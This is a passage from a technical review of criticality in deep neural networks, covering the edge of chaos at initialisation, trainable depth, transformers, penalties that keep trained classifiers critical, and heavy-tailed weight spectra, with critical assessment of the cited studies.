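The network is in the ordered phase if χ is below 1 and in the chaotic phase if it is above 1. At the edge of chaos, χ is 1, so (ln χ)/2, which corresponds to the Lyapunov exponent, is zero. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that the squared gradient also changes by a factor of χ per layer during backpropagation, so the same boundary separates vanishing gradients from exploding ones.

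The calculation is simplest for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for half of all sums and 0 for the other half, so χ = σ_w²/2 and the critical weight variance is 2. Engineers call this choice He initialisation.

| Weight variance σ_w² | χ | Squared gradient after 50 layers (starting from 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
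| 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.02 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 117 |

In ReLU networks without biases, q also changes by a factor of σ_w²/2 per layer, so it has a steady value only at the critical variance, σ_w² = 2. The boundary for ReLU networks is then a single point, whereas for hyperbolic-tangent networks it is a curve that starts at σ_w² = 1 with no biases and reaches σ_w² = 1.95 at a bias variance of 0.09.

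### How deep a network can train

In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a depth scale of ξ = −1/ln χ layers, which is 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 100 at χ = 0.99. In the chaotic phase, nearly all pairs of inputs end up equally different, so information about which ones were similar is again lost. The depth scale is finite in both phases and infinite at the boundary between them.

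To test whether this scale limits training, Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with weight variances from 1 to 4, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Networks could be trained if they were shallower than about 6ξ, the depth at which the signal has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The limit was similar for both sets of images, two training algorithms and different lengths of training, but the multiple of six is unexplained.

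For the ordered phase, the rule gives the smallest χ at which a network of a given depth should still train:

| Depth (layers) | Smallest trainable χ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 |
| 10,000 | 0.9994 |

A 20-layer network can start far from the boundary, but a 10,000-layer network must start very close to it.

Dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units, removes the boundary. Two copies of the same input pass through different sets of units and never become identical, so there is no ordered phase and therefore no transition. Schoenholz and colleagues found that switching off just 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Shallower networks with dropout could still be trained, although they had no critical point.

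Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, found the same boundary in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small sets of weights called kernels. Until then, engineers had trained networks of hundreds of layers only by using special components. Xiao and colleagues trained plain networks of up to 10,000 layers without these components by initialising them at the boundary. The deepest network reached 99% accuracy on new MNIST images and 82% on CIFAR-10, and needed no more passes through the training data than a network of 1,250 layers.

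### Differences between critical networks

Starting at criticality was necessary but not sufficient to train these very deep networks. χ is an average over all the ways two signals can differ, so it can equal 1 even if a layer stretches one direction in a hundred tenfold and shrinks all the others to zero. Xiao and colleagues therefore also used orthogonal weights, which act like a rotation and preserve the length of every signal. They compared two networks of 4,000 layers with the same critical weight variance. The one with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10,000 training steps, while the one with independent random weights was still below 60% after 90,000.

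A network's position along the boundary also affects whether it can be trained. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 300 layers of 300 units on MNIST for ten passes through the data. Training succeeded only near the end of the boundary where the biases are small. At a bias variance of 0.0063, it failed for every weight variance they tried. They attribute this to a second critical point, at σ_w² = 1 with no biases, where the strength of the signal responds most sharply to a change in the weights. Biases blur this point, just as constant input blurs the transition in models of quasicriticality. The weight variance at which the signal strength was most sensitive closely tracked the weight variance at which training began to succeed.

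A simpler explanation is available, because even at χ = 1 a network preserves only very small differences. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes the difference between two inputs as ε, which is 1 minus their correlation. On the boundary, after L layers, it has shrunk to

ε_L = ε₀ / (1 + aε₀L),

where a is larger for stronger signals and so grows with the bias variance. At a bias variance of 0.0063, a is about 0.045. Two pairs of inputs with differences of 1 and 0.1 then have differences of 0.069 and 0.043 after 300 layers, so a tenfold contrast has shrunk to less than twofold. In Caesar's simulations, networks began to lose information about similarity when aL exceeded about 2. For 300 layers, that happens at a bias variance of only about 0.0003. Compression could therefore account for the failures without a second critical point. The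 two explanations make the same prediction here, and only an experiment that varies sensitivity and compression separately could decide between them.

Caesar also calculated how the boundary moves in networks of realistic width. Suppose each layer multiplies a squared difference by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average squared difference over many networks stays constant, but only because it grows a lot in a few of them. In most networks it shrinks by 1% every two layers. A typical network therefore needs slightly larger weights to stay at the boundary than it would at infinite width. At a width of 64 and a bias variance of 0.05, the correction to the weight variance is about 0.14. Without it, a typical squared difference shrinks 14-fold over a hundred layers.

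The correction made little difference to accuracy. Caesar trained a hundred hyperbolic-tangent networks of width 64 from each of several starting points, for two passes through MNIST.

| Starting point | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered phase (σ_w² = 1/3) | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Chaotic phase (σ_w² = 2) | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Boundary for infinite width, no biases (σ_w² = 1) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
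| Boundary for infinite width, position chosen for the depth | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| The same, corrected for width | 95.2% | 90.3% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is about what guessing achieves. With 32 layers, networks that started in the chaotic phase did almost as well as those on the boundary. With 96 layers, accuracy differed by 18 percentage points between the two positions on the infinite-width boundary, while correcting for width added only one point, which is within the margin of error. Part of the 18-point gap comes from a different choice of weights in the first layer. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) similarly concludes that starting on the edge of chaos is necessary for the best trainability but does not guarantee it.

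### Residual connections and normalisation

Most modern networks contain two components that make the starting weights matter less. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a signal can pass through even if the layer contributes little. A normalisation layer rescales the signal to a standard size. In *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians*, Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) showed that a network with full-strength residual connections and LayerNorm, a common type of normalisation, is critical whatever the variance of its starting weights.

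*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) extended this result to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Each block has an attention layer that mixes information between tokens and a small fully connected network that processes each token separately.

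In the pre-LN design, LayerNorm rescales the signal before each of these two steps, and a residual connection adds the step's output to the original signal. Every block then adds about the same variance. After b blocks the total variance is proportional to b, so the next block changes the signal by only about one part in b. That block multiplies the squared gradient by roughly 1 + ζ/b, where ζ lies between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors grows as b^ζ. Gradients therefore grow as a power of the depth, whereas in a plain network away from the boundary they grow or shrink exponentially.

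The value of ζ depends only on the relative strength of the attention layers and the fully connected networks, so multiplying all their weights by the same factor leaves it unchanged. For the standard vision transformer that Alekseev tested, ζ is about 2/3, so the squared gradient grows only about five times as much across 128 blocks as across 12. This transformer's weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a plain ReLU network 768 units wide, that standard deviation would give χ = 0.15, and a squared gradient would shrink to about two ten-billionths of its original size over 12 layers.

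"Critical" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere in the debate. It means that gradients do not grow or shrink exponentially. With this design, that is true for any weight variance, so changing the variance does not take the network across a phase boundary, and no tuning is needed.

Removing LayerNorm brings some of the sensitivity back. Some recent transformers replace it with an S-shaped function applied to each number separately. Alekseev calculated that gradients in these networks grow towards the earlier layers as the exponential of the square root of the depth, faster than any power law. Alekseev calls this regime subcritical, even though the gradients grow. In training runs on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the pre-LN transformers stayed stable when Alekseev increased the depth or multiplied the starting weights by up to four. The transformers with the S-shaped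 function failed beyond a certain depth or weight scale, unless the function started with a gentle slope. Each setting had only one short run, so the results show large differences in stability but are weak evidence about final accuracy.

Other methods account for depth or width directly. If each of L blocks multiplies the squared gradient by 1 + a/L, for some constant a, the product of these factors never exceeds e^a, however deep the network is. Engineers can achieve this by shrinking each block's contribution as they add blocks. ReZero starts every block's contribution at zero, so signals and gradients initially pass through unchanged. For width, dividing the weight variance by N keeps χ the same in narrow and wide networks. Newer schemes also scale the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so that settings chosen on a small network still work on a large one.

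Some starting values still harm performance in networks with normalisation layers. Ghavasieh and colleagues varied the scale parameter of these layers in untrained ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. The networks' activity changed most sharply when the parameter was near 1. Earlier tests had found good performance from about 0.1 to 1, depending on the learning rate, and worse performance above 1. The values that work well therefore span a roughly tenfold range below the transition.

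### Attention has its own transition

Attention can also fail in ways that the theory of plain networks does not cover. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) analyses the scores that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. If the starting scores are small, every token takes nearly the same average of all the tokens, and they all become alike after enough layers. If the scores are large, each token draws on a few others, determined by the random weights, and training becomes unstable.

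For infinitely long sequences, a sharp phase transition separates the two cases. With T unrelated tokens of standard size, it occurs when the scores have a standard deviation of √(2 ln T), or about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. Training works below the transition if the residual connections are strong enough to keep the tokens distinct. Giorlandino and Goldt tested this on a 60-layer language model trained on short stories. They tried two starting points in the region where training should succeed and two in each of the regions where it should fail. The results matched the predictions.

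This transformer has a phase transition, but it is safe to initialise it only well away from that point, because in sequences of realistic length the scores already begin to behave irregularly at half the critical value. The older boundary, the edge of chaos, still matters for extremely deep networks. To send signals through an unlimited number of layers, Giorlandino and Goldt recommend a modified form of attention, with the fully connected networks initialised at the edge of chaos.

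### Whether deep networks have to start at a critical point

In the interview with Middlebrooks, Hengen said it was "carved in stone" that deep models must start at a critical phase transition or they will not learn. Hengen linked this to the brain's need to process information well in unpredictable tasks.

The statement is nearly true for plain networks with hundreds or thousands of layers, but false for deep networks in general. Caesar's 32-layer networks learned after being initialised in the chaotic phase, networks with dropout learn even though they have no critical point, and pre-LN transformers learn from a wide range of starting weights. The statement could be made to cover all these networks by calling them critical because their gradients neither vanish nor explode, but it would then mean only that a network cannot learn if the learning signal fails to reach its weights, which requires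 no phase transition.

The inference from deep networks to brains is even weaker. Plain deep networks need χ close to 1 because training sends gradients back through hundreds of layers, and nobody has shown that brains learn this way.

Critically initialised networks start near a boundary because engineers found that they train better there. This is a clear example of a causal claim that is very hard to establish for brains. The example shows that tuning a network to a boundary can be worthwhile, but here engineers did the tuning, and the benefit was that very deep networks could learn.

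### Trainability is not the same as good computation

A network that trains easily does not necessarily compute well, and different measures of quality favour different phases. Poole and colleagues measured the complexity of the functions that random networks compute by feeding in inputs arranged in a circle and tracking how the circle's shape changed from layer to layer. In the chaotic phase, the total curvature of the resulting curve grew exponentially with depth. By this measure, the functions are most complex beyond the boundary, where gradients explode and deep networks are hard to train.

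Trainability also differs from generalisation, which is accuracy on examples that were not in the training data. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz's *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) identified large ranges of starting values from which networks can memorise their training data but completely fail to generalise. The fully connected networks that Schoenholz and colleagues could train reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 55% on new ones.

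Starting at the boundary does not guarantee that a very deep convolutional network will classify new images well. With one type of critical orthogonal weights, networks of up to thousands of layers learned the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell as depth increased. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues found that the kernels gradually erased spatial detail by averaging neighbouring parts of the image in every layer. Concentrating the starting weights at the centre of each kernel preserved the detail. Accuracy on new images was about 70% for a 2,048-layer network with the old kernels and 82% for a 10,000-layer network with the new ones, although both started at χ = 1. Even with the better kernels, adding layers beyond the first tens or hundreds did not improve accuracy on new images.

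All of these calculations describe random weights, and training changes the weights and therefore χ. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales. But *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) reports that the right amount of regularisation (a penalty that limits the size of the weights) can keep a network at the edge of chaos during training, and that the network generalises best there. A network that starts at criticality may or may not stay there, so its state after training has to be measured separately.

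## Trained artificial networks: measured distance from criticality and performance

Researchers determine how far a trained network is from the boundary by measuring how it responds to its inputs. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, measured 80 image classifiers this way and concluded that a decade of progress in AI had unintentionally moved successful networks towards criticality. They also trained networks to stay critical, and reported that this raised accuracy and prevented two known failures.

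### Eighty image classifiers

Vock and Meisel began with untrained networks of 1,000 layers. Dynamic range peaked where signals neither died out nor grew, as Kinouchi and Copelli's theory suggests. The critical weight strength fell as layers got wider, roughly as width to the power −0.55. They describe this as a finite-size effect, but a simpler explanation is that a unit with four times as many random inputs receives a sum about twice as large, so it needs weights half as strong.

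The 80 trained classifiers come from 21 architecture families, date from 2012 to 2022, and sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Vock and Meisel calculated two measures for each network. The first, σ, is the average size of the network's outputs divided by the average size of its inputs, and it equals 1 at criticality. The second is a Lyapunov exponent, (ln s)/L, where s is the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change in the image and L is the number of modules (layers and similar components).

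All 80 exponents were positive, so every network was supercritical, and networks with exponents closer to zero were more accurate. Accuracy rose with year of publication (a rank correlation of 0.72) while the exponent fell (−0.46). To compare criticality with size as predictors of accuracy, Vock and Meisel fitted statistical models with a separate average for each family. The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each model attributes to the listed quantities rather than to the family.

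| Quantities in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov exponent | 32% |
| Distance of σ from 1 | 30% |
| Both criticality measures | 51% |
| Number of parameters | 7% |
| Number of modules | 20% |
| Both size measures | 16% |
| All four | 61% |

The criticality measures predicted accuracy better than size did, and they still contributed when the model included size. Adding the number of parameters to a model that already included the number of modules lowered the figure from 20% to 16%, so the percentages are not shares of a fixed total.

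### Year, training recipe and module count

None of these models included the year of publication or the method of training. Between 2012 and 2022 engineers introduced better architectures, longer training and stronger regularisation, any of which could have raised accuracy and lowered the exponent. Giving each family its own average partly corrects for this, because the members of a family usually date from the same year. But the percentages in the table still include differences between families that happen to correlate with the exponent.

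Comparing two versions of the same architecture is more informative. In 2021 the library that hosts the networks released new weights for many of them. Median accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, went from 76.1% to 80.9%. In most networks s fell and σ moved closer to 1. But the median change in σ's distance from 1 was only 0.10, and the interquartile range of the changes was more than four times as large.

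The new weights came from a new training recipe, which, according to a supplement by Vock and Meisel, lengthened training from 90 to 600 passes through the data and changed more than a dozen other settings. Some of these changes probably affect σ and s directly. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 90% instead of 100% and to spread the rest over all the classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss is then lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by ln 9,001, or about 9.1. Without smoothing, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the scores keep growing. The new recipe may therefore have improved accuracy and reduced the outputs for separate reasons.

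The exponent also depends on depth by definition. If s = 100, the exponent is 0.23 for a network with 20 modules and 0.023 for one with 200. A deeper network therefore looks more critical even if it is equally sensitive to its input, and deeper networks also tend to be more accurate. Vock and Meisel found that s itself was also lower in more accurate networks, so the division by L cannot explain the whole correlation. But the models in the table used the exponent, and its coefficient shrank from −4.2 to −3.0 when the number of modules was included.

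A more basic problem is that both measures depend on the scale of the outputs, which does not affect accuracy. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so dividing the final layer's weights and biases by ten shrinks every score tenfold but leaves the chosen class unchanged. It also reduces σ and s tenfold and lowers the exponent of a 50-module network by 0.046. A suitable divisor could bring the average exponent of any of the 80 networks to exactly zero without changing any classifications. Distance from the boundary, measured this way, therefore cannot be what makes a classifier accurate, although it may reflect something that does.

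### Training networks to stay critical

An intervention can get around the confounding by year and recipe. Vock and Meisel added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + c × (target exponent − measured exponent)²,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. They first tried it on a network with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 500 units, that learned to read the handwritten digits of MNIST. Under ordinary training the exponent stayed above zero. With the penalty it settled near zero, and test accuracy improved for all four initialisation schemes they tried.

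They also ran 105 networks with target exponents of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 and penalties of different strengths. Accuracy was highest with an exponent near zero and a modest penalty, but the effect was small. Average accuracy was 98.5%, and moving the exponent one standard deviation closer to zero added about 0.2 percentage points, or about 20 more correct classifications among the 10,000 test images.

This could be ordinary regularisation. Lowering a positive exponent makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and engineers already regularise networks by penalising sensitivity. Such penalties work best at moderate strength, because a network that barely responds to its input can't separate the classes. We should therefore expect performance to peak at an intermediate exponent with or without a phase boundary.

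The peak's position near zero also doesn't mean much, because the exponent depends on the units of the input. Vock and Meisel rescaled the pixels to lie between −1 and 1. If the same network received the original values, from 0 to 255, and rescaled them in its first layer, it would classify every image identically, but its exponent would be about 1.6 lower. The exponent is an average over layers, so one rescaling hardly matters in a network with hundreds of them, but this network has only three layers of weights. Vock and Meisel compared their penalty with ordinary training. Comparing it with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), or with a penalty on s that has no particular target, would test whether the critical value itself matters.

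The second test concerned loss of plasticity, in which a network that learns many tasks in succession gradually becomes worse at learning new ones. The network learned 2,000 tasks, each of which was to tell two ImageNet classes apart. Under standard training, accuracy fell while the exponent rose well above zero. Continual backpropagation, an existing remedy that resets a small fraction of little-used units, prevented both changes. The criticality penalty worked equally well. When Vock and Meisel plotted accuracy against the exponent, the results for the two methods fell on one curve. They concluded that distance from criticality controls accuracy under both methods.

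The shared curve is the paper's best evidence for a common cause, but that cause need not be criticality. For instance, both methods may keep weights from growing too large, which would hold down the exponent and could also keep the network able to learn. Among the runs with the penalty, where accuracy averaged 86.6%, the exponent again had a small effect, about 0.24 percentage points per standard deviation. Strengthening the penalty had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by about 0.5 points per standard deviation.

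The penalty had its largest effect in training on generated data. When each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output, the output deteriorates until it is useless, which is called model collapse. Vock and Meisel reproduced this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each digit into 20 numbers and reconstructs it. After 40 generations, a classifier trained on the ordinary model's reconstructions scored 10%, which is chance, while one trained on reconstructions from the model with the penalty scored 94.7%.

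In this case the penalty had to stop the exponent from falling, so it did more than limit sensitivity, which counts in favour of the method. But a collapsed model produces the same image whatever its input, so s is close to zero and the exponent is negative by definition. The negative exponent therefore describes the collapse and can't also be its cause. A penalty that keeps the model's output dependent on its input should prevent collapse even if zero is not a special value. Vock and Meisel found the best reconstructions near zero, but zero was the target in every run, so they could not have discovered a better target. The ordinary model's exponent was closest to zero between about generations 15 and 25, just before the model collapsed.

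### A local rule that reaches the boundary

The penalty requires a calculation over the whole network, which a brain could hardly perform. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, replaced it with a rule that each unit applies to itself. A unit strengthens some of its incoming connections if its output varies little from image to image, and weakens some if its output varies a lot. Networks with nine hidden layers, started on both sides of the boundary, all ended with σ close to 1 and an exponent close to zero.

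Part of this result follows from the design of the rule. The threshold between "little" and "a lot" is the average variation of the input pixels, so the rule pulls every unit towards the activity level of the input. In this paper, σ is the variation of the outputs divided by that of the inputs, so σ should approach 1. The exponent is a more independent check.

Vock and Meisel then alternated the rule with ordinary training on MNIST. Ordinary training alone drove the exponent above zero, and the rule counteracted this, more effectively with larger steps. But accuracy fell as the steps grew, and the most accurate network was the one trained without the rule, which was also the furthest from the boundary. Holding a network near the boundary is therefore not enough to improve it. This result is not evidence that the boundary is harmful, however, because the rule does not depend on the task and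 partly undoes what the network has learned.

### The edge of stability

Ordinary training by itself brings networks to a different kind of boundary, between stable and unstable gradient descent. Suppose the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl with curvature h. A gradient-descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so the steps converge if h is below 2/η and overshoot by more each time if h is above it. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when gradient descent uses the full data set at every step, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01) and then hovers there.

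At the edge of stability, the sequence of weights from one training step to the next becomes unstable. Training towards this boundary resembles self-organisation to a critical point, but the boundary is distinct from the edge of chaos, which concerns the signal passing from layer to layer. Halving the learning rate moves the edge of stability from 200 to 400 without changing the outputs of a network with given weights. A network at the edge of stability can therefore be ordered or chaotic in the sense that matters for its computation.

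### Avalanches in artificial networks

Ghavasieh and colleagues applied avalanche analysis to untrained artificial networks of 3,000 layers by sending random inputs through them. They defined an avalanche's duration as the number of layers for which the signal stayed stronger than the input, and its size as the total excess over those layers. They used about four million avalanches at each width to estimate the exponents for very wide networks. These exponents match those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling signal that a magnet emits as its magnetisation changes in jumps.

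| System | τ | α | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained deep networks | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.53 (fit), 1.58 (shape collapse) |
| Barkhausen noise, measured | 1.33 | 1.50 | |
| Random walk | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Critical branching process | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The exponents also match those of a random walk, as given in *Avalanche size distribution in a random walk model* and *The effect of thresholding on temporal avalanche statistics* (2008). They probably match because the inputs were so weak that the networks were almost linear. In a linear network, each layer multiplies the squared signal by a random factor close to 1, so the logarithm of the squared signal takes a random step in every layer, with a standard deviation of about √(2/N), or 0.045 at a width of N = 1,000. An avalanche lasts until this walk returns to its starting level.

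The average step is zero when the weight variance is about 1 + 1/N. Ghavasieh and colleagues likewise had to set the variance slightly above 1, and by more in narrower networks. They chose the values that gave the straightest lines on log-log plots, so the straight lines are not independent evidence of criticality. The random walk has no drift at the true boundary, so the power laws in these networks mark a real transition. But theorists had already located that transition without using avalanches, and the exponents don't show how units activate one another. *Time-series thresholding and the definition of avalanche size* (2019) notes that it is debatable whether excursions of this kind should count as avalanches.

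In three untrained ResNets, Ghavasieh and colleagues found γ close to 2, as in a branching process, but the power laws were weaker.

In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time) to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They trained 28 networks of each size, from 8 to 128 units, and treated a unit as active when its value was far from its average. After training, avalanche sizes followed a power law with a cut-off in the smallest networks but not in larger ones. Wilting and Priesemann's multistep estimator gave a branching ratio of about 0.9 for the smallest networks and lower still for larger ones.

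Yet most of the networks reached about 87% accuracy regardless of size, so those closer to criticality had no visible advantage on this task. A ratio of 0.9 is also not very close to criticality, since Levina and Priesemann used that value for their subcritical comparison.

The contrast in avalanche sizes may come partly from how an avalanche is defined. If units were independent and their values followed a bell curve, a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations would leave all 8 units of a small network silent in 32% of time steps. All 128 units of a large network would be silent in only about one step in 100 million, so an avalanche would almost never end. The units are not independent, but the effect must still be large. The difference in branching ratio is more reliable, because it persisted when Ren and Feng used no threshold.

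Even in the smallest networks, the power law can arise without a critical point. Ren and Feng explain it by supposing that each review produces its own branching ratio, always below 1, and that averaging over reviews mixes many subcritical processes. The same kind of mixing produces power laws in unconnected neurons whose firing rate drifts.

### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Another proposed sign of criticality is in a network's weights, so researchers can check for it without running the network. For a layer with weight matrix W, they calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns of input. Random weights give eigenvalues within a narrow range, but trained networks often have a few much larger ones, which give the distribution a long tail. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney fitted power laws to these tails and proposed that the exponent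 predicts a model's quality without test data. According to *SETOL* (2025), which develops a theory of the effect, models tend to be better with smaller exponents, at least between 2 and 6.

The connection with criticality starts as an analogy. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that strongly correlated physical systems near a phase transition also have power laws with shared exponents, but it considers several possible sources of heavy-tailed spectra. *SETOL* goes further by borrowing from renormalisation, the theory of how a system looks at different scales. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) explains that SETOL assumes a layer close to its optimal state satisfies a condition resembling one step of renormalisation. The theory therefore assumes scale invariance rather than deriving it from training.

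*SETOL* also describes 2 as a critical value, on the basis that the variance of the eigenvalues is infinite below it. But the variance of a power-law density is already infinite below 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2. Both are finite in any actual matrix, because it has finitely many eigenvalues. A threshold in the shape of a distribution is also not a phase boundary in the network's dynamics.

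Researchers also disagree about what the exponents mean. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats values from 2 to 4 as healthy and values below 2 as a sign of overfitting. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that researchers often interpret values below 2 as signs of specialisation and self-organised criticality. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* calls its warning bands heuristic.

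The shape of the matrix also affects the exponent. In a large random matrix with suitably scaled weights, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4 if the matrix is square, but between 0.56 and 1.56 if it has 16 times as many rows as columns. An elongated layer can therefore look less heavy-tailed than a square one for reasons unrelated to how well it has learned. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) corrects for this by analysing submatrices with a fixed ratio of rows to columns. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why heavy tails could accompany good performance, but in its model the best degree of heaviness also depends on the matrix's shape, which would make a single healthy range for all layers unlikely.

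The dispute over fitting power laws also applies to trained networks. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compared power laws with other distributions in two language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. The comparison with a lognormal was inconclusive for all 145 matrices of the first model and all 64 of the second. The power law fitted clearly better than even an exponential in only 14 and 5 matrices, respectively. The reason may be that the matrices have too few eigenvalues. The layers of GPT-2 Large are 1,280 units wide, so a matrix has at most 1,280 eigenvalues, and only the largest belong to the tail. In the earlier example, distinguishing a lognormal from a power law took about 1,700 values, even when they covered two full decades.

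*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* also found that the exponent after training correlates strongly with the exponent before it. The paper attributes the supposedly good range of 2 to 6 to standard initialisation and the regularising effect of the training algorithm. So even apart from the inconclusive fit, a low exponent could reflect the engineer's choice of starting weights more than the quality of learning.

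A comparison of language models supports the same conclusion. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) trained transformers with ordinary LayerNorm and others with an S-shaped function in its place, using the same amount of text. In one comparison, with 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the layers in the altered model had exponents below 6, against 63.6% in the ordinary one. By Martin and Mahoney's criterion the altered model should have been better, but its loss on new text was 27.9% higher on average over three training runs. The spectra came from a single run of each design. The exponent might still rank models that share an architecture, but here it failed at the task for which it would be most useful, choosing between designs without testing them.
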